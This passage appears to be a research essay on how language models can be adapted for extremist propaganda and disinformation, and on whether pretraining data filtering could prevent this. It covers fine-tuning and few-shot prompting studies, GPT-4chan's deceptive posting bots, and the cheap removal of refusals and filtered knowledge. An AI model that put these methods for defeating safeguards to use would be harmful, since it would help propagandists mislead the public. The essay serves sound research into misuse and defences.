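When OpenAI released the full GPT-2, it cited a Middlebury study, *The Industrialization of Terrorist Propaganda* (2019). For the study, Newhouse, Blazakis and McGuffie collected texts from four ideologies: white supremacy, jihadist Islamism, anarchism and Marxism-Leninism. They fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-2 on each collection, then prompted each copy and gathered about 50 outputs from it. For the white supremacist model they used full-length manifestos, so that it would write like the mass shooters who had published such documents. McGuffie and Newhouse later explained that the team chose a modest rented computer to match what a group without a state sponsor could afford. Training took 10 to 12 hours.

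The researchers extracted keywords and clustered the texts by topic to check whether the outputs fitted the ideology. An anarchist model that often writes about prisons, police and the state, as its source texts do, has at least picked up the movement's subjects. The models were fairly consistent by this standard and answered most prompts with convincingly radical text.

In one of the more informative kinds of failure, a model asserted a view that its source had quoted only to rebut. A socialist pamphlet might quote a factory owner's claim that strikes hurt workers, then rebut it over two pages. The training loss counts the owner's sentences the same as the pamphleteer's, so the model learns to write both. If it then produces the owner's claim without the rebuttal, the output is propaganda for the side the pamphlet opposed.

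Keyword and topic measures often miss this mistake, because the owner and the pamphleteer both write about strikes, wages and workers. The models' outputs may therefore have been less consistent in opinion than in vocabulary. Fifty outputs is also a small sample. If 40 of them expressed the intended view, the model's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 69 to 91 percent.

Apart from testing detectors, the researchers measured only the texts' consistency. The study therefore shows that GPT-2 could write recognisable extremist propaganda, but not whether it would persuade anyone.

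### Getting the same text from a prompt

A year later, McGuffie and Newhouse found that GPT-3 needed only a few examples in its prompt to do what had taken hours of fine-tuning with GPT-2. Their clearest demonstration used QAnon, a conspiracy theory about a secret ring of powerful child abusers. When they first asked GPT-3 plain questions about it, the answers were neutral and mostly accurate. One stated that there was no evidence that "Q", the theory's anonymous source, was a military intelligence official. They then placed three questions with conspiratorial answers at the top of the prompt and repeated the original questions. GPT-3 now gave the answers a believer would give, and described Q as a government insider.

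GPT-3 had learned from the web what QAnon's followers believe and how outsiders describe them, and three examples were enough to switch it from one to the other. It could also continue a neo-Nazi forum thread in the voices of several users. Given two real antisemitic comments in Russian, it wrote new ones in Russian from English instructions, though with more grammatical mistakes than it made in English.

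These experiments were demonstrations rather than measurements. To avoid picking only the best results, McGuffie and Newhouse took their samples from the first or second attempt at each prompt. But they didn't report how often the model failed, and they judged the text themselves, using four features of online radicalisation drawn from earlier research, such as whether a text helps to build a strong group identity. They recommended that later work survey how believable and effective such text is.

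In *Truth, Lies, and Automation* (2021), Buchanan and colleagues at CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, came closer to measuring effects. They tested GPT-3 on six tasks common in disinformation campaigns.

| Job | What the operator wants | How GPT-3 did |
|---|---|---|
| Reiteration | Many short messages on one theme, such as denying climate change | Excelled with little human help |
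| Elaboration | A medium-length story that fits a worldview, from a headline | Did well; fine-tuning made the results consistent |
| Manipulation | A news article rewritten from a new angle | Did reasonably well, in a small test |
| Seeding | A new conspiracy theory | Easily copied QAnon's style; effect on followers unknown |
| Wedging | Messages that set particular groups against one another | With a human partner, produced credible messages in minutes |
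| Persuasion | A change in readers' opinions | With a human partner, changed survey answers on two foreign policy issues |

In their last test, Buchanan and colleagues showed people short messages about withdrawing from Afghanistan and about sanctions on China, which GPT-3 had written and the researchers had selected. The share of respondents who opposed sanctions doubled after they read five messages against them, according to CSET. Breaking Defense's *Researchers Warn Of 'Dangerous' Artificial Intelligence-Generated Disinformation At Scale* (2021), which reported on a discussion of the study, gives a smaller figure: readers were 50 percent more likely than a control group to oppose sanctions. Either would be a large effect for five short messages. But respondents read the messages because researchers had asked them to, and few people scrolling through social media would read them. Most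 people also probably hold weaker opinions about sanctions on China than about abortion or immigration. Micah Musser, one of the researchers, said that nobody knew how long the effect would last.

The human partner's role affects how all these results should be interpreted. GPT-3 called Donald Trump "Mayor Trump" in an article about a protest in Washington, and a person had to catch the mistake before the researchers showed the article to colleagues, most of whom had trouble telling whether a human or a machine had written it. Errors also became more likely as texts got longer, so tweets suited the model best. However, Buchanan and colleagues called their results a low-end estimate, because a real propagandist would have more resources and fewer scruples.

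In this study, fine-tuning helped mainly with medium-length stories, making the results more consistent. Andrew Lohn, another of the researchers, told the audience that half an hour of training on a fairly small dataset had turned GPT into "a New York Times writer".

Both studies weakened the case for treating fine-tuning as the main danger, since prompting requires no corpus and no skill in training models. However, the Middlebury comparison changed both the method and the model. GPT-3 has 175 billion weights, more than 100 times as many as GPT-2, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of prompting from the effect of using a much better model. A fine-tuned GPT-3 might have performed far better than a prompted one, but neither study tested this across the six jobs.

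### How refusals changed the comparison

The 2020 version of GPT-3 had no refusal training. OpenAI's safeguards were mostly limits on who could use the model and for what. Once developers added refusal training, a prompt that had worked on GPT-3 might produce only a refusal, and fine-tuning became useful again for removing refusals.

Fine-tuning regained only part of its importance, because refusal training often failed to stop this kind of writing. For *Evaluation of LLM Vulnerabilities to Being Misused for Personalized Disinformation Generation* (2024), researchers asked several models to write news articles built around false narratives. An automated evaluator then judged separately whether each article agreed with the narrative and whether it disagreed. The researchers counted an article as agreeing only if it at least partly supported the narrative and did not also dispute it. Every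 model except Google's Gemma produced mostly agreeing articles.

Asking about agreement directly is a better test than counting keywords, since it would catch a model that argued for the wrong side. *Disinformation Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2023) had used a similar approach with human judges. Two of them rated each of 840 texts from seven models for coherence, resemblance to a news article and stance. They also counted the arguments for and against the narrative, including ones that the prompt hadn't supplied, which shows whether a model can invent support for a claim as well as repeat it. The judges belonged to the research team and were all European men, so their ratings are weak evidence of how other readers would respond.

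Evaluating generated disinformation is expensive. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a large comparison of models across many abilities, included two of CSET's six tasks, reiteration and wedging. The researchers generally preferred automatic scoring, but no established automatic method existed for disinformation, so they hired people to rate the outputs and cut the comparison from 30 models to six. The cost probably helps explain why so few studies of propaganda have large samples.

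Removing refusals is also a different use of fine-tuning from the one Middlebury tested. A propagandist can take an uncensored model, which somebody else may have fine-tuned without using any propaganda, and prompt it with a few examples of the desired style. Refusal training therefore gave propagandists a new reason to want altered weights, but it did little to show that they need a model trained on their own movement's writing.

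### Partisan news and social media

In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) studied how a model is affected by ordinary partisan writing, which is less unusual than extremist manifestos. They built six collections of about equal size, one from news outlets and one from the discussion site Reddit for each of the left, centre and right. They filtered out posts that seemed hateful because they didn't want to create a hateful model. They then continued training two models, GPT-2 and RoBERTa, on each collection. RoBERTa fills in missing words and is more useful for classifying text than for writing it.

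The researchers measured the models' politics with the political compass test, a questionnaire of 62 statements that gives a person two scores from −10 to 10, one from liberal to conservative on social questions and the other from left to right on economics. RoBERTa filled the gap in a sentence of the form "I ___ with this statement", and the researchers compared the total probability it gave to words such as "agree" with the total for words such as "oppose". GPT-2 wrote replies, and a separate program judged whether each reply agreed with the statement.

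The largest change came from left-leaning Reddit posts, which moved RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 on the conservative side to 3.03 on the liberal side. Most other changes were small. The Reddit collections moved RoBERTa's social score by an average of 1.60 points and its economic score by 0.61. News articles moved the social score less, by an average of 0.64 points, and the economic score more, by 0.90. Feng and colleagues also divided the collections at Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2017. Text from after that date usually left the models further from the centre than earlier text did.

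Feng and colleagues also tried to make RoBERTa extremely partisan by training it on more text and for longer, but this didn't work. The model stayed near the centre on economics, and its scores on social questions moved but never came close to 10 or −10. The researchers found this mildly reassuring but warned that other methods might succeed.

The reassurance seems limited, because training only pushes a model to match its corpus. If typical posters on a left-leaning forum would score −3 on the test, training on more of their posts should move the model toward −3 but not past it. A propagandist who wanted a more extreme model would choose a more extreme corpus, whereas Feng and colleagues removed the most hateful posts from theirs.

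Critics of the test find some of its statements vague and its scoring unclear, and it concentrates on Western political disputes. Its statements cover general principles, which may differ from the topics argued about in the training texts, and other experiments have found that political shifts weaken on topics further from the training material. GPT-2 also didn't always address the statement it was given. When Feng and colleagues presented the statement that a mother's first duty is to be a homemaker, the reply was about women entrepreneurs and hiring. They reduced the noise by repeating each prompt ten times and discarding unclear replies, but the resulting score is still a rough measure of anything one could call a political opinion.

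In the second half of the study, Feng and colleagues trained each partisan version of RoBERTa to detect hate speech and misinformation, using the same labelled examples for all. The ordinary RoBERTa, without partisan training, had a balanced accuracy of 88.8 percent on misinformation (the average of its accuracy on true items and its accuracy on false ones). The table gives the results for the partisan versions, with separate scores for detecting hate speech against two of the ten groups the researchers examined.

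| Partisan training | Misinformation, balanced accuracy | Hate speech against Black people | Hate speech against white people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning news | 88.6 | 89.9 | 86.2 |
| Left-leaning Reddit | 87.8 | 89.8 | 85.1 |
| Right-leaning news | 86.5 | 88.8 | 86.4 |
| Right-leaning Reddit | 86.0 | 88.0 | 86.9 |

The overall losses were modest, at most 2.8 points on misinformation, but the errors varied with the models' political slant. The left-leaning versions were generally better at recognising hate speech against minorities, and the right-leaning ones at recognising it against men and white people. Each version was also less likely to flag misinformation from outlets that shared its slant. A social media platform that built its filters on a slanted model could therefore enforce its rules unevenly while the filters' overall accuracy still looked normal.

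These differences persisted after a second round of training on identical examples, which suggests that partisan text changed the model in ways that later training did not fully undo. When Feng and colleagues combined the partisan versions into a single detector, it identified misinformation with 90.9 percent accuracy, two points above ordinary RoBERTa. Supporters of open release could fairly cite this result as evidence that training a model on propaganda can help people detect it. The researchers nevertheless decided not to publish their most partisan models.

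### Whether experts can recognise an imitation

Extremist groups have vocabularies and phrasing that outsiders find hard to copy. *Is AI-Generated Extremism Credible?* (Baele, Naserian and Katz, 2024) tested whether a fine-tuned model could copy them well enough to deceive specialists. The researchers generated imitations of paragraphs from the magazines of the jihadist group ISIS and of posts from forums of "incels", men who blame women for their lack of sexual relationships. The judges were academics who had published peer-reviewed research specifically on the language of these texts.

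In the first part of the experiment, the experts had to separate ISIS or incel texts from other texts, without knowing that a language model had written some of them. They attributed the fake ISIS paragraphs to ISIS in 87 percent of their judgements. The figure for genuine ISIS paragraphs was 86 percent, according to the summary that Baele's team wrote for CREST, a British research centre on security threats. In the second part, the researchers told the experts that some of the texts were machine-written. The experts then did only slightly better than guessing, and had little confidence in their answers.

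The second result is more impressive. An expert who doesn't suspect a forgery will naturally attribute a paragraph full of ISIS's usual themes to ISIS when the other texts come from different sources. The 87 percent therefore mainly shows that the imitations stayed on subject and sounded right. Once the experts were looking for forgeries, they could search for subtler mistakes, but still mostly missed them.

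But the model had human help. Baele and his colleagues generated thousands of texts and found that many were obviously "junk". Most of the rest became credible only after somebody who knew the group's language made small corrections, for instance to confused geography. A small minority were highly credible without correction. Longer texts needed more correction. The result therefore applies to short passages generated by a model and corrected by a knowledgeable editor, which is a realistic arrangement for a propaganda operation but weaker evidence about automatic production. The experiment predates ChatGPT, and a current model would presumably produce less junk.

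In their guide for CREST, Baele's team argued that mass-producing convincing extremist prose requires a fine-tuned model, because the text has to reproduce the group's particular language. McGuffie and Newhouse, at Middlebury, had concluded instead that GPT-3 needed only a few examples. Neither team had blind judges compare the two methods. Baele's judges saw no text from a prompted model, and the Middlebury team did not use blind judges. Including paragraphs from a prompted GPT-3 in the expert survey would have done much to settle the disagreement.

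The academics judged whether ISIS could have written a paragraph, not whether it would persuade anyone. A potential recruit might reject a perfect imitation, or be persuaded by a clumsy one that no expert would accept.

### GPT-4chan

In 2022 Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher who makes popular YouTube videos, released a fine-tuned model among the people it imitated, which none of these studies did. He fine-tuned GPT-J, an open-weight model from the research group EleutherAI, on posts from 4chan's "politically incorrect" board, where anonymous users often write racist, antisemitic and misogynistic abuse. Other researchers had already published the posts, 134.5 million of them according to The Next Web, as a dataset covering 2016 to 2019. Kilcher called the result GPT-4chan and said it captured the board's mix of "offensiveness, nihilism, trolling, and deep distrust of any information".

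Kilcher then connected the model to several bots that posted on the board as if they were people. On the first day they wrote about 15,000 posts, more than a tenth of everything posted there that day. He made some changes and ran the bots for another day, and the total passed 30,000 posts in 7,000 threads. Engadget's *AI trained on 4chan's most hateful board is just as toxic* reported that many users took roughly two days to notice that something was wrong.

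The bots' behaviour exposed them more than their prose did. They posted far too often and all over the board, their account location was the Seychelles, and some of their posts were blank. Despite these signs, many users noticed only one of the bots. People were still accusing one another of being machines days after Kilcher had switched all the bots off.

The board was an easy place to test deception. Posts are short, authors are anonymous, and strange or incoherent remarks attract little attention, so a model can make many mistakes without standing out. Kilcher considered writing a paper about the experiment as a kind of Turing test, a test of whether people can tell a machine from a human, but dropped the idea. He had no comparison group and didn't measure whether the bots changed anyone's views or made real users more abusive. The posting shows little more than that one person could fill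 a noticeable part of a forum with synthetic abuse for two days.

Kilcher also wrote that GPT-4chan was more truthful than GPT-J and GPT-3 by standard measures, because it scored slightly higher on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to catch models that repeat popular misconceptions. Andrey Kurenkov explained in The Gradient (2022) why the score doesn't support this claim. All these models did worse than random guessing on the multiple-choice version of the test, because the wrong answers include beliefs that are common on the web and the models had learned those beliefs. So anything that makes such a model's answers more random will raise its score.

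For example, suppose each question has five possible answers, so random guessing gets 20 percent right. A model that has absorbed many misconceptions might get only 10 percent. If fine-tuning damages that model so that it answers half of the questions at random, it will get 20 percent of those right and 10 percent of the others, for an overall score of 15 percent. Its score has risen by half, although it has learned nothing true. Kurenkov suspected that something similar had happened to GPT-4chan, and thought that fine-tuning GPT-J on random strings of characters would have produced an even better score.

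GPT-4chan also did better when it had to write out its answers, but the scoring rules may have helped. TruthfulQA counts an answer as truthful if it avoids stating anything false, so a refusal, an expression of doubt or an irrelevant remark can all pass. Another language model graded the answers, and it had not been prepared for 4chan-style text. Kilcher later said that he had meant to expose flaws in the benchmark. The flaws were real, but Kurenkov could not find anywhere that Kilcher had presented the result that way. Researchers who see a model's truthfulness score rise after fine-tuning it on conspiracy texts should first check whether the model has simply become less coherent.

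Kilcher published the weights on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, along with a page where people could try the model and a warning about its likely output. He had contacted the company beforehand, but its tool for limiting downloads to approved people wasn't ready. After researchers complained, Hugging Face rushed out a first version of the tool and restricted the model, then disabled access entirely. According to Fortune (2022), the company's chief executive, Clément Delangue, wrote that the posting experiment was "pretty bad and inappropriate" and that the company would probably have tried to discourage it if Kilcher had asked. By the time access ended, people had downloaded the model more than 1,400 times, and several had put copies elsewhere.

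Researchers raised two main objections, one of which concerned the bots. Lauren Oakden-Rayner, an AI safety researcher at the University of Adelaide, said that no ethics board would have approved an experiment that exposed people to tens of thousands of abusive posts without their knowledge. Hundreds of AI researchers and developers signed a statement, circulated by Percy Liang and Rob Reich of Stanford, that condemned the deployment. The statement accepted that someone might reasonably train a model on toxic speech to study or detect it.

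The other objection was to publishing the weights. Kilcher replied that nobody had shown him a concrete case of harm, or a likely one that GPT-2 or GPT-J couldn't also have caused. He added that he had kept the bots' code private. This was an informal version of the marginal-risk argument, and it was partly right about the weights, because GPT-J and the 4chan posts were already public and anyone with the skill could have made the same model. Kurenkov answered that the release spared less skilled people this work, and that asking for examples of harm within days was like publishing a malware kit and demanding to see the victims. The project had taken Kilcher about three months, though much of that presumably went into the bots and the video.

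Kurenkov's stronger argument was that releasing the model had little benefit. Earlier researchers had trained models to generate hate speech as training data for detectors, and had published their methods and results but not the models. Kilcher asked researchers to contact him for the records of the bots' conversations, and could have shared the weights the same way. Few people needed an unrestricted copy, so even a small added risk was hard to justify.

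The marginal-risk defence doesn't answer the complaint about the bots, because it concerns what strangers might have done with another model, and Kilcher himself was responsible for the 30,000 posts. He said that users of the board expect bots and vile language, which may be true, but that doesn't change his responsibility.

### What nobody has compared

Changes in how models are trained could make an extremist corpus more valuable. *IYKYK* (2025) observes that developers now typically remove toxic text before pretraining, which could leave models worse at handling "cryptolects", the coded language that extremists use among themselves. A model that has never seen a group's slang can't be prompted to use it fluently, except by copying examples in the prompt. To study the problem, the researchers gathered 19.4 million posts from the white supremacist forum Stormfront and a misogynist incel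 forum. They tested whether chat models could recognise and interpret such language, and whether further training on the posts helped models that classify text. Their aim was defensive, and they did not train a model to write in this language.

Other recent experiments trained newer models on liberal and conservative conversations, or on web pages about villains, and found changes in political leaning or tone. But no published study seems to have compared a leading open-weight model of 2025 or 2026 trained on a real collection of propaganda with the same model given only a good prompt. Middlebury compared a fine-tuned small model with a prompted large one. Feng and colleagues compared models before and after training but didn't try to produce the same slant with a prompt. Baele's team and Kilcher tested only fine-tuned models.

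In 2023, Goldstein and colleagues listed as an open question whether propagandists would do better with models adapted to their purpose than with generic ones. They pointed out that an operator might fine-tune a smaller, less capable model instead of relying on a large one. This suggests also comparing a small fine-tuned model with a large prompted one, which matters to anyone who has only an ordinary computer. If the small model matched the large one in a single narrow style, hardware would be even less of an obstacle.

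How much fine-tuning improves on prompting probably depends on the task. For tweets and short comments, a prompted model was already good enough in 2020, so fine-tuning can't add much. It could help more with coded language that the developer filtered out, and with long exchanges in which a prompted model might drop its assumed beliefs when challenged. These are guesses based on the older experiments, and researchers could test them fairly easily with blind readers. They have good reasons to hesitate, because they would have to build a propaganda model and, to test persuasion properly, show its output to people. The same concerns lead researchers to filter their training texts and withhold their models, so the published experiments probably understate what a less careful person could produce.

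## Filtering the training data

Refusal training leaves a model's knowledge in the weights, where anyone who downloads them can get at it. A developer could instead remove propaganda, conspiracy sites and hate forums from the pretraining data and release a model that never learned from them. This would suit open-weight models well, because users can't reactivate knowledge that the weights don't contain. Researchers have had real success filtering out material on dangerous biology. Filtering looks much less promising for propaganda, mainly because propagandists can supply the missing documents themselves.

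### How developers filter

The filters that need the least computation reject whole websites. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes a blocklist of 4.6 million web domains and a score for each web address based on the words in the address. Such a list could remove an entire neo-Nazi forum, but it would miss the same posts on an unlisted blog. Developers also choose pages that resemble sources they trust. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues recount in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) that, for GPT-3, OpenAI favoured web pages that resembled Wikipedia, books and the collection it had built for GPT-2.

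Other filters look for forbidden words. Google's C4, a collection of web text from 2019, left out every page that contained a word on a public list of obscenities and slurs. Such a filter removes both a racist threat that contains a listed word and a court judgment that quotes it. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, compared versions of C4 with and without the word list. The list removed about 8 percent of the pages but 21 percent of the text, presumably because long pages are more likely to include a listed word.

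Classifiers can take some context into account. A developer trains a small model on passages that people have labelled, then uses it to score every page. Perspective, a widely used classifier, estimates how likely people are to find a comment toxic, on a scale from 0 to 1. The developer then deletes pages that score above a chosen threshold. *Toxicity of the Commons* (2024) notes that many of the classifiers developers have used are proprietary and that outsiders can't inspect them.

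All these filters miss some harmful pages and delete some harmless ones. Lowering a classifier's threshold catches more harmful pages but also deletes more harmless ones. Suppose a trillion-token collection contains one billion tokens of propaganda, or 0.1 percent. A filter that catches 99 percent of the propaganda leaves ten million tokens of it, about as much text as 80 novels. If the filter also wrongly flags 1 percent of everything else, it deletes about ten billion harmless tokens, roughly ten times the amount of propaganda it catches.

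Ten million tokens is a hundred-thousandth of the collection, but even small remnants can affect what a model learns. Rathi and Radford (2026) note in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that GPT-2 learned basic French from stray phrases in English pages.

Developers seldom publish enough detail for outsiders to judge their filters. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a new language model, lists the removal of duplicates, sexual content and sensitive personal information, but no step that targets propaganda. It leaves "tailored proactive detection for individual harms" to future work.

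### A filter for dangerous biology

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) report the most thorough test of filtering for open-weight models. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens, and tried to keep some of the models ignorant of biology that might help somebody build a weapon. To avoid working with real weapons knowledge, they used fairly harmless facts from the same fields as a stand-in.

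O'Brien and colleagues' filter had two stages. A language model first compiled a list of technical terms from 24,453 biology documents. About 92 percent of the pretraining documents contained too few of these terms to be flagged. A small classifier could then check the flagged documents and keep the harmless ones, using less than 1 percent of the computing needed to train the model. The researchers preferred to delete too much, so they removed every flagged document from the first 500 billion tokens. They used the classifier only for the last 50 billion tokens, in one of their two filtered models.

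The unfiltered model scored 43 percent on multiple-choice questions that other models couldn't guess from the options alone, while the filtered models scored 34 to 35 percent. Random guessing would score 25 percent. On questions that didn't display the options, the filtered models did about as well as chance. They showed no general loss on tests of other knowledge.

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the models on biology papers. The filtered models resisted this for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, whereas safeguards that developers add after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles didn't restore the knowledge either, though it quickly undid those safeguards.

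Filtering resists fine-tuning better than other safeguards do, but anyone who has the right documents can overcome it cheaply. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that reversing the *Deep Ignorance* filter would cost such a person less than $100. They also trained models of protein sequences without any viral proteins, then fine-tuned them on the missing ones. About $80 of computing restored the lost performance, even for their largest model. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps of fine-tuning isn't much, and they expect getting the documents to be the main obstacle. The biology documents and tests they used had cost more than $200,000 to produce.

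The filter also failed when the missing information was in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. When the prompt included the relevant abstract, the filtered models answered about as well as the unfiltered one. A second safeguard, which scrambles a model's internal activity on dangerous subjects, prevented this. But no combination of defences worked when a model was both fine-tuned and given the missing information in its prompt.

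Better filters may last longer. Rathi and Radford deleted individual tokens about medicine instead of whole documents. On medical text, their largest filtered model did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. When they deleted whole documents, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. Both methods worked better on larger models, which is encouraging for filtering technical knowledge out of modern ones.

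### Whether it would work for propaganda

A developer could remove every extremist forum from the training data and still have a model that can write an angry speech. A propagandist needs fluent prose, a sense of what angers people and some public facts, all of which the model can learn from newspapers, novels, advertisements and sermons. The facts a novice needs to make a weapon, by contrast, appear in few documents.

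O'Brien and colleagues suspected that filtering can keep a model from learning precise knowledge but not from developing a tendency, such as writing abuse or complying with harmful requests. They tested this on two small chat models from *Safety Pretraining* (2025), one of which was trained on data with most toxic and harmful text removed. They fine-tuned both on 3,900 examples of harmful requests with compliant answers. The filtered model and its variants resisted only slightly better on average, and a few examples in the prompt overcame their resistance more easily than that of the unfiltered models.

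That is the closest published evidence on the question, but the models had only 1.7 billion weights and the examples covered harmful requests in general. A larger model fine-tuned on real propaganda might behave differently.

Rathi and Radford suggest a reason for the difference. A model that has never learned about medicine can recognise a medical question as unfamiliar, but abuse consists largely of words that the model has seen in other contexts, so a filter can't make them unfamiliar. The same is true of most propaganda. For example, a developer couldn't remove the words in "They are lying to you about the water" from the training data without also removing a great deal of ordinary text.

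The earlier picture of a model as a blend of authors gives a rough idea of how little a filter might achieve. Moon-hoax believers began with 2 percent of the blend, and three of their posts in the prompt raised their share to 91 percent. Suppose a filter removes 99 percent of what believers have written, reducing their initial share to 0.02 percent. Three posts would then raise it to only 9 percent, but five would raise it to 87 percent, so the propagandist would need only two or three more posts than before.

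This calculation assumes that the model can still learn to write like the believers from the remaining 1 percent. It probably can, since they write mostly ordinary English about a famous public event. If it can't, fine-tuning will teach it directly, because training rewards the model for matching whatever documents it is given.

Those documents are also easy to find. Kilcher, for instance, trained GPT-4chan on posts that other researchers had published. Political movements usually give their writing away because they want people to read it. A provider can screen documents that customers upload for hosted fine-tuning, but nobody screens the data people use to train models on their own computers.

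Filtering is more likely to work against extremists' coded language. Like technical knowledge, this language is narrow, and few documents outside the movement explain it. But filtering it out would also hamper moderators, who need models that understand it.

### What toxicity filters cost

Longpre and colleagues measured this trade-off by training 28 models, each with 1.5 billion weights, on different selections from the same collections of text. Models trained on more strictly filtered data generated less toxic text but were worse at recognising toxicity, even after further training on labelled examples. The models best at recognising toxicity were trained on collections with the least toxic pages removed. The strictest toxicity filter removed 39 percent of C4 and lowered average performance on question answering by 2.7 percent, though losing so much text may explain part of the decline.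 A light filter that removed 2 percent did no measurable harm.

Filtering for quality doesn't solve the problem. Longpre and colleagues found that it improved most abilities but made models more likely to write toxic text. Books, for instance, scored well on quality but contained more profanity and sexual content than the other sources.

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, went further and trained a model on only the cleanest 22 percent of C4. They gave models the openings of texts and generated 25 continuations of each. With toxic openings, the chance that Perspective rated at least one continuation as toxic fell from 87 percent to 41 percent, so the filtered model still often produced toxic text despite having very little of it in its training data. The 41 percent is probably too high, since human readers found that most of the passages Perspective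 flagged from heavily filtered models weren't toxic.

The strict filter reduced general performance about as much as shrinking the model to a third of its size. The model's predictions worsened more for text about women than for text about men, and more for African-American English than for white Americans' English. Welbl and colleagues also found the word "gay" in 30 percent of the passages that Perspective marked as toxic.

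Dodge and colleagues found a similar pattern in C4, where filtering with a word list disproportionately removed writing by and about minorities, including text in African-American English and discussions of gay and transgender people. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) traces such errors in classifiers to the labelled examples used to train them. Minority dialects and words such as "Muslim" appear unusually often in passages that people labelled toxic, so classifiers learn to associate them with toxicity.

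Newer work suggests that the problem persists. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) surveyed 55 technical reports, tested the filters they describe, and found that filters which removed harmful content also left vulnerable groups less well represented. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), two linguistics students read 500 web sentences and would have kept 88.5 percent of those that filters had flagged. The researchers deliberately included many sentences on which automated systems disagreed, so the error rate on ordinary web text may be lower. The study's four filters also let through 2,948 sentences that another safety tool classed as toxic or demeaning. Tightening the filters to catch those would presumably delete still more harmless text.

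Including some toxic text in the training data may even make a model easier to correct. For *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025), Li, Chen and colleagues trained small models on C4 with varying amounts of 4chan added, up to a quarter of the total. They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic, including steering, which shifts a model's internal activity while it writes. The table shows average toxicity scores from 0 to 100 on one of their two tests.

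| Correction after pretraining | No 4chan text | 10 percent 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| An instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Fine-tuning on good answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on pairs of better and worse answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Models trained on some 4chan text started out more toxic than models trained without it, but were less toxic after every correction. Li and colleagues think this exposure gives a model a clearer internal representation of toxicity, which steering can suppress with less damage to other abilities. Steering became less effective when 4chan text exceeded about 10 percent of the training data. Strong steering also made the models noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text.

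For a hosted model, this is a good argument against strict filtering, because the provider controls the correction. The argument is weaker for an open-weight model, because a propagandist can switch off the steering or train away the correction and recover the more toxic model in the top row. The developer therefore has to choose between a model that behaves better for ordinary users and one that is slightly less abusive when someone is determined to misuse it.

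Developers can also rewrite harmful pages instead of deleting them. *Safety Pretraining* turned harmful web pages into conversations in which an assistant declines a request and explains why. The model still encounters the subject, but in examples that teach it to refuse.

### Why falsehood is harder to filter than abuse

A reader can usually recognise a racial insult from the page alone, but the people who rated toxicity for Welbl and colleagues still agreed only moderately well. Judging whether a claim is false requires evidence from elsewhere, and a filter would have to check claims against such evidence across billions of pages.

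Dodge and colleagues observe that the truth of many statements also depends on when somebody made them. "There is no vaccine against Covid-19" was true in June 2020 and false a year later. A filter would therefore need the date each page was written, which is often missing from web pages. Dodge and colleagues had to rely on the date when the Internet Archive first recorded a page, and the archive had recorded only about 65 percent of the addresses in C4.

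A word filter that removes misinformation would also remove articles that correct it, because corrections repeat the claims they reject. An article debunking the claim that the moon landings were faked has to mention the waving flag and the missing stars, so it shares most of its vocabulary with articles that promote the claim. If the filter deleted it, the training data would lose its best source on why the claim is wrong. A classifier would have to distinguish authors who believe the claim from those who don't, in novels, satire and court transcripts as well as ordinary articles.

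Favouring reputable sources doesn't reliably keep misinformation out of the training data. In 2002 and 2003, leading newspapers published reports about Iraqi weapons of mass destruction that turned out to be false. A filter that favoured those newspapers would have kept the reports and might have excluded some obscure writers who doubted them. It would also miss propaganda made from true statements, such as a website that reports burglaries only when immigrants commit them.

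Somebody also has to decide which contested claims to filter out, and mistakes are expensive to correct after pretraining. Facebook could lift its ban on posts claiming that the Covid virus was man-made by changing a rule. A developer that had deleted the same claims from its training data could add them back through fine-tuning, but might have to pretrain the model again to repair its broader understanding of the debate.

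Because of these problems, some researchers prefer to keep falsehoods in the training data and label them. *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models* (2025), a position paper, proposes devoting 5 to 10 percent of fine-tuning text to false claims that fact-checkers have examined, each marked as false and paired with a correction. That would teach a model about common falsehoods. But fact-checkers would still have to decide the contested cases, and anyone with the weights could train the model to repeat the claims without the corrections.

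### Fine-tuning filtered and unfiltered twins

Researchers could settle much of this by pretraining two models of the same size on the same amount of text, one with propaganda and one without. They would fine-tune both on the same real propaganda, pausing after 100 posts, 1,000, 10,000 and so on. At each pause, some readers would judge how authentic the writing seemed without knowing which model produced it, and others would answer questions about their opinions before and after reading it. To test whether any difference came only from having less text to learn from, the researchers would also pretrain a third model after deleting an equal amount of text at random.

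How much filtering hinders propagandists depends on how much propaganda the filtered model needs before it writes as well as an otherwise identical unfiltered model. If it needs hundreds of millions of tokens, filtering would considerably hinder the many small movements that haven't written that much. If it needs only a few thousand posts, filtering would delay a propagandist by perhaps an afternoon. The results from the small chat models make a quick recovery seem more likely, but they aren't strong enough to rule out a useful delay.

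The researchers should also prompt both models with a few sample posts before any fine-tuning, because a filter that fails against trained propagandists could still hinder people who only know how to write a prompt.

The experiment wouldn't be very expensive. O'Brien and colleagues needed about 15,600 hours of processor time to train each model, which would cost about $63,000 at the $4 an hour that Maiwald and colleagues assume. They also published their unfiltered model and its training data, so another team could use that model as one twin and pay to train only the others.

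## Refusals, monitoring and detection once the weights are public

Developers filter data before training a model. Most other controls on misuse come later, and work best, or work only, while the model stays on its provider's computers.

| Control | Hosted model | Downloaded model |
|---|---|---|
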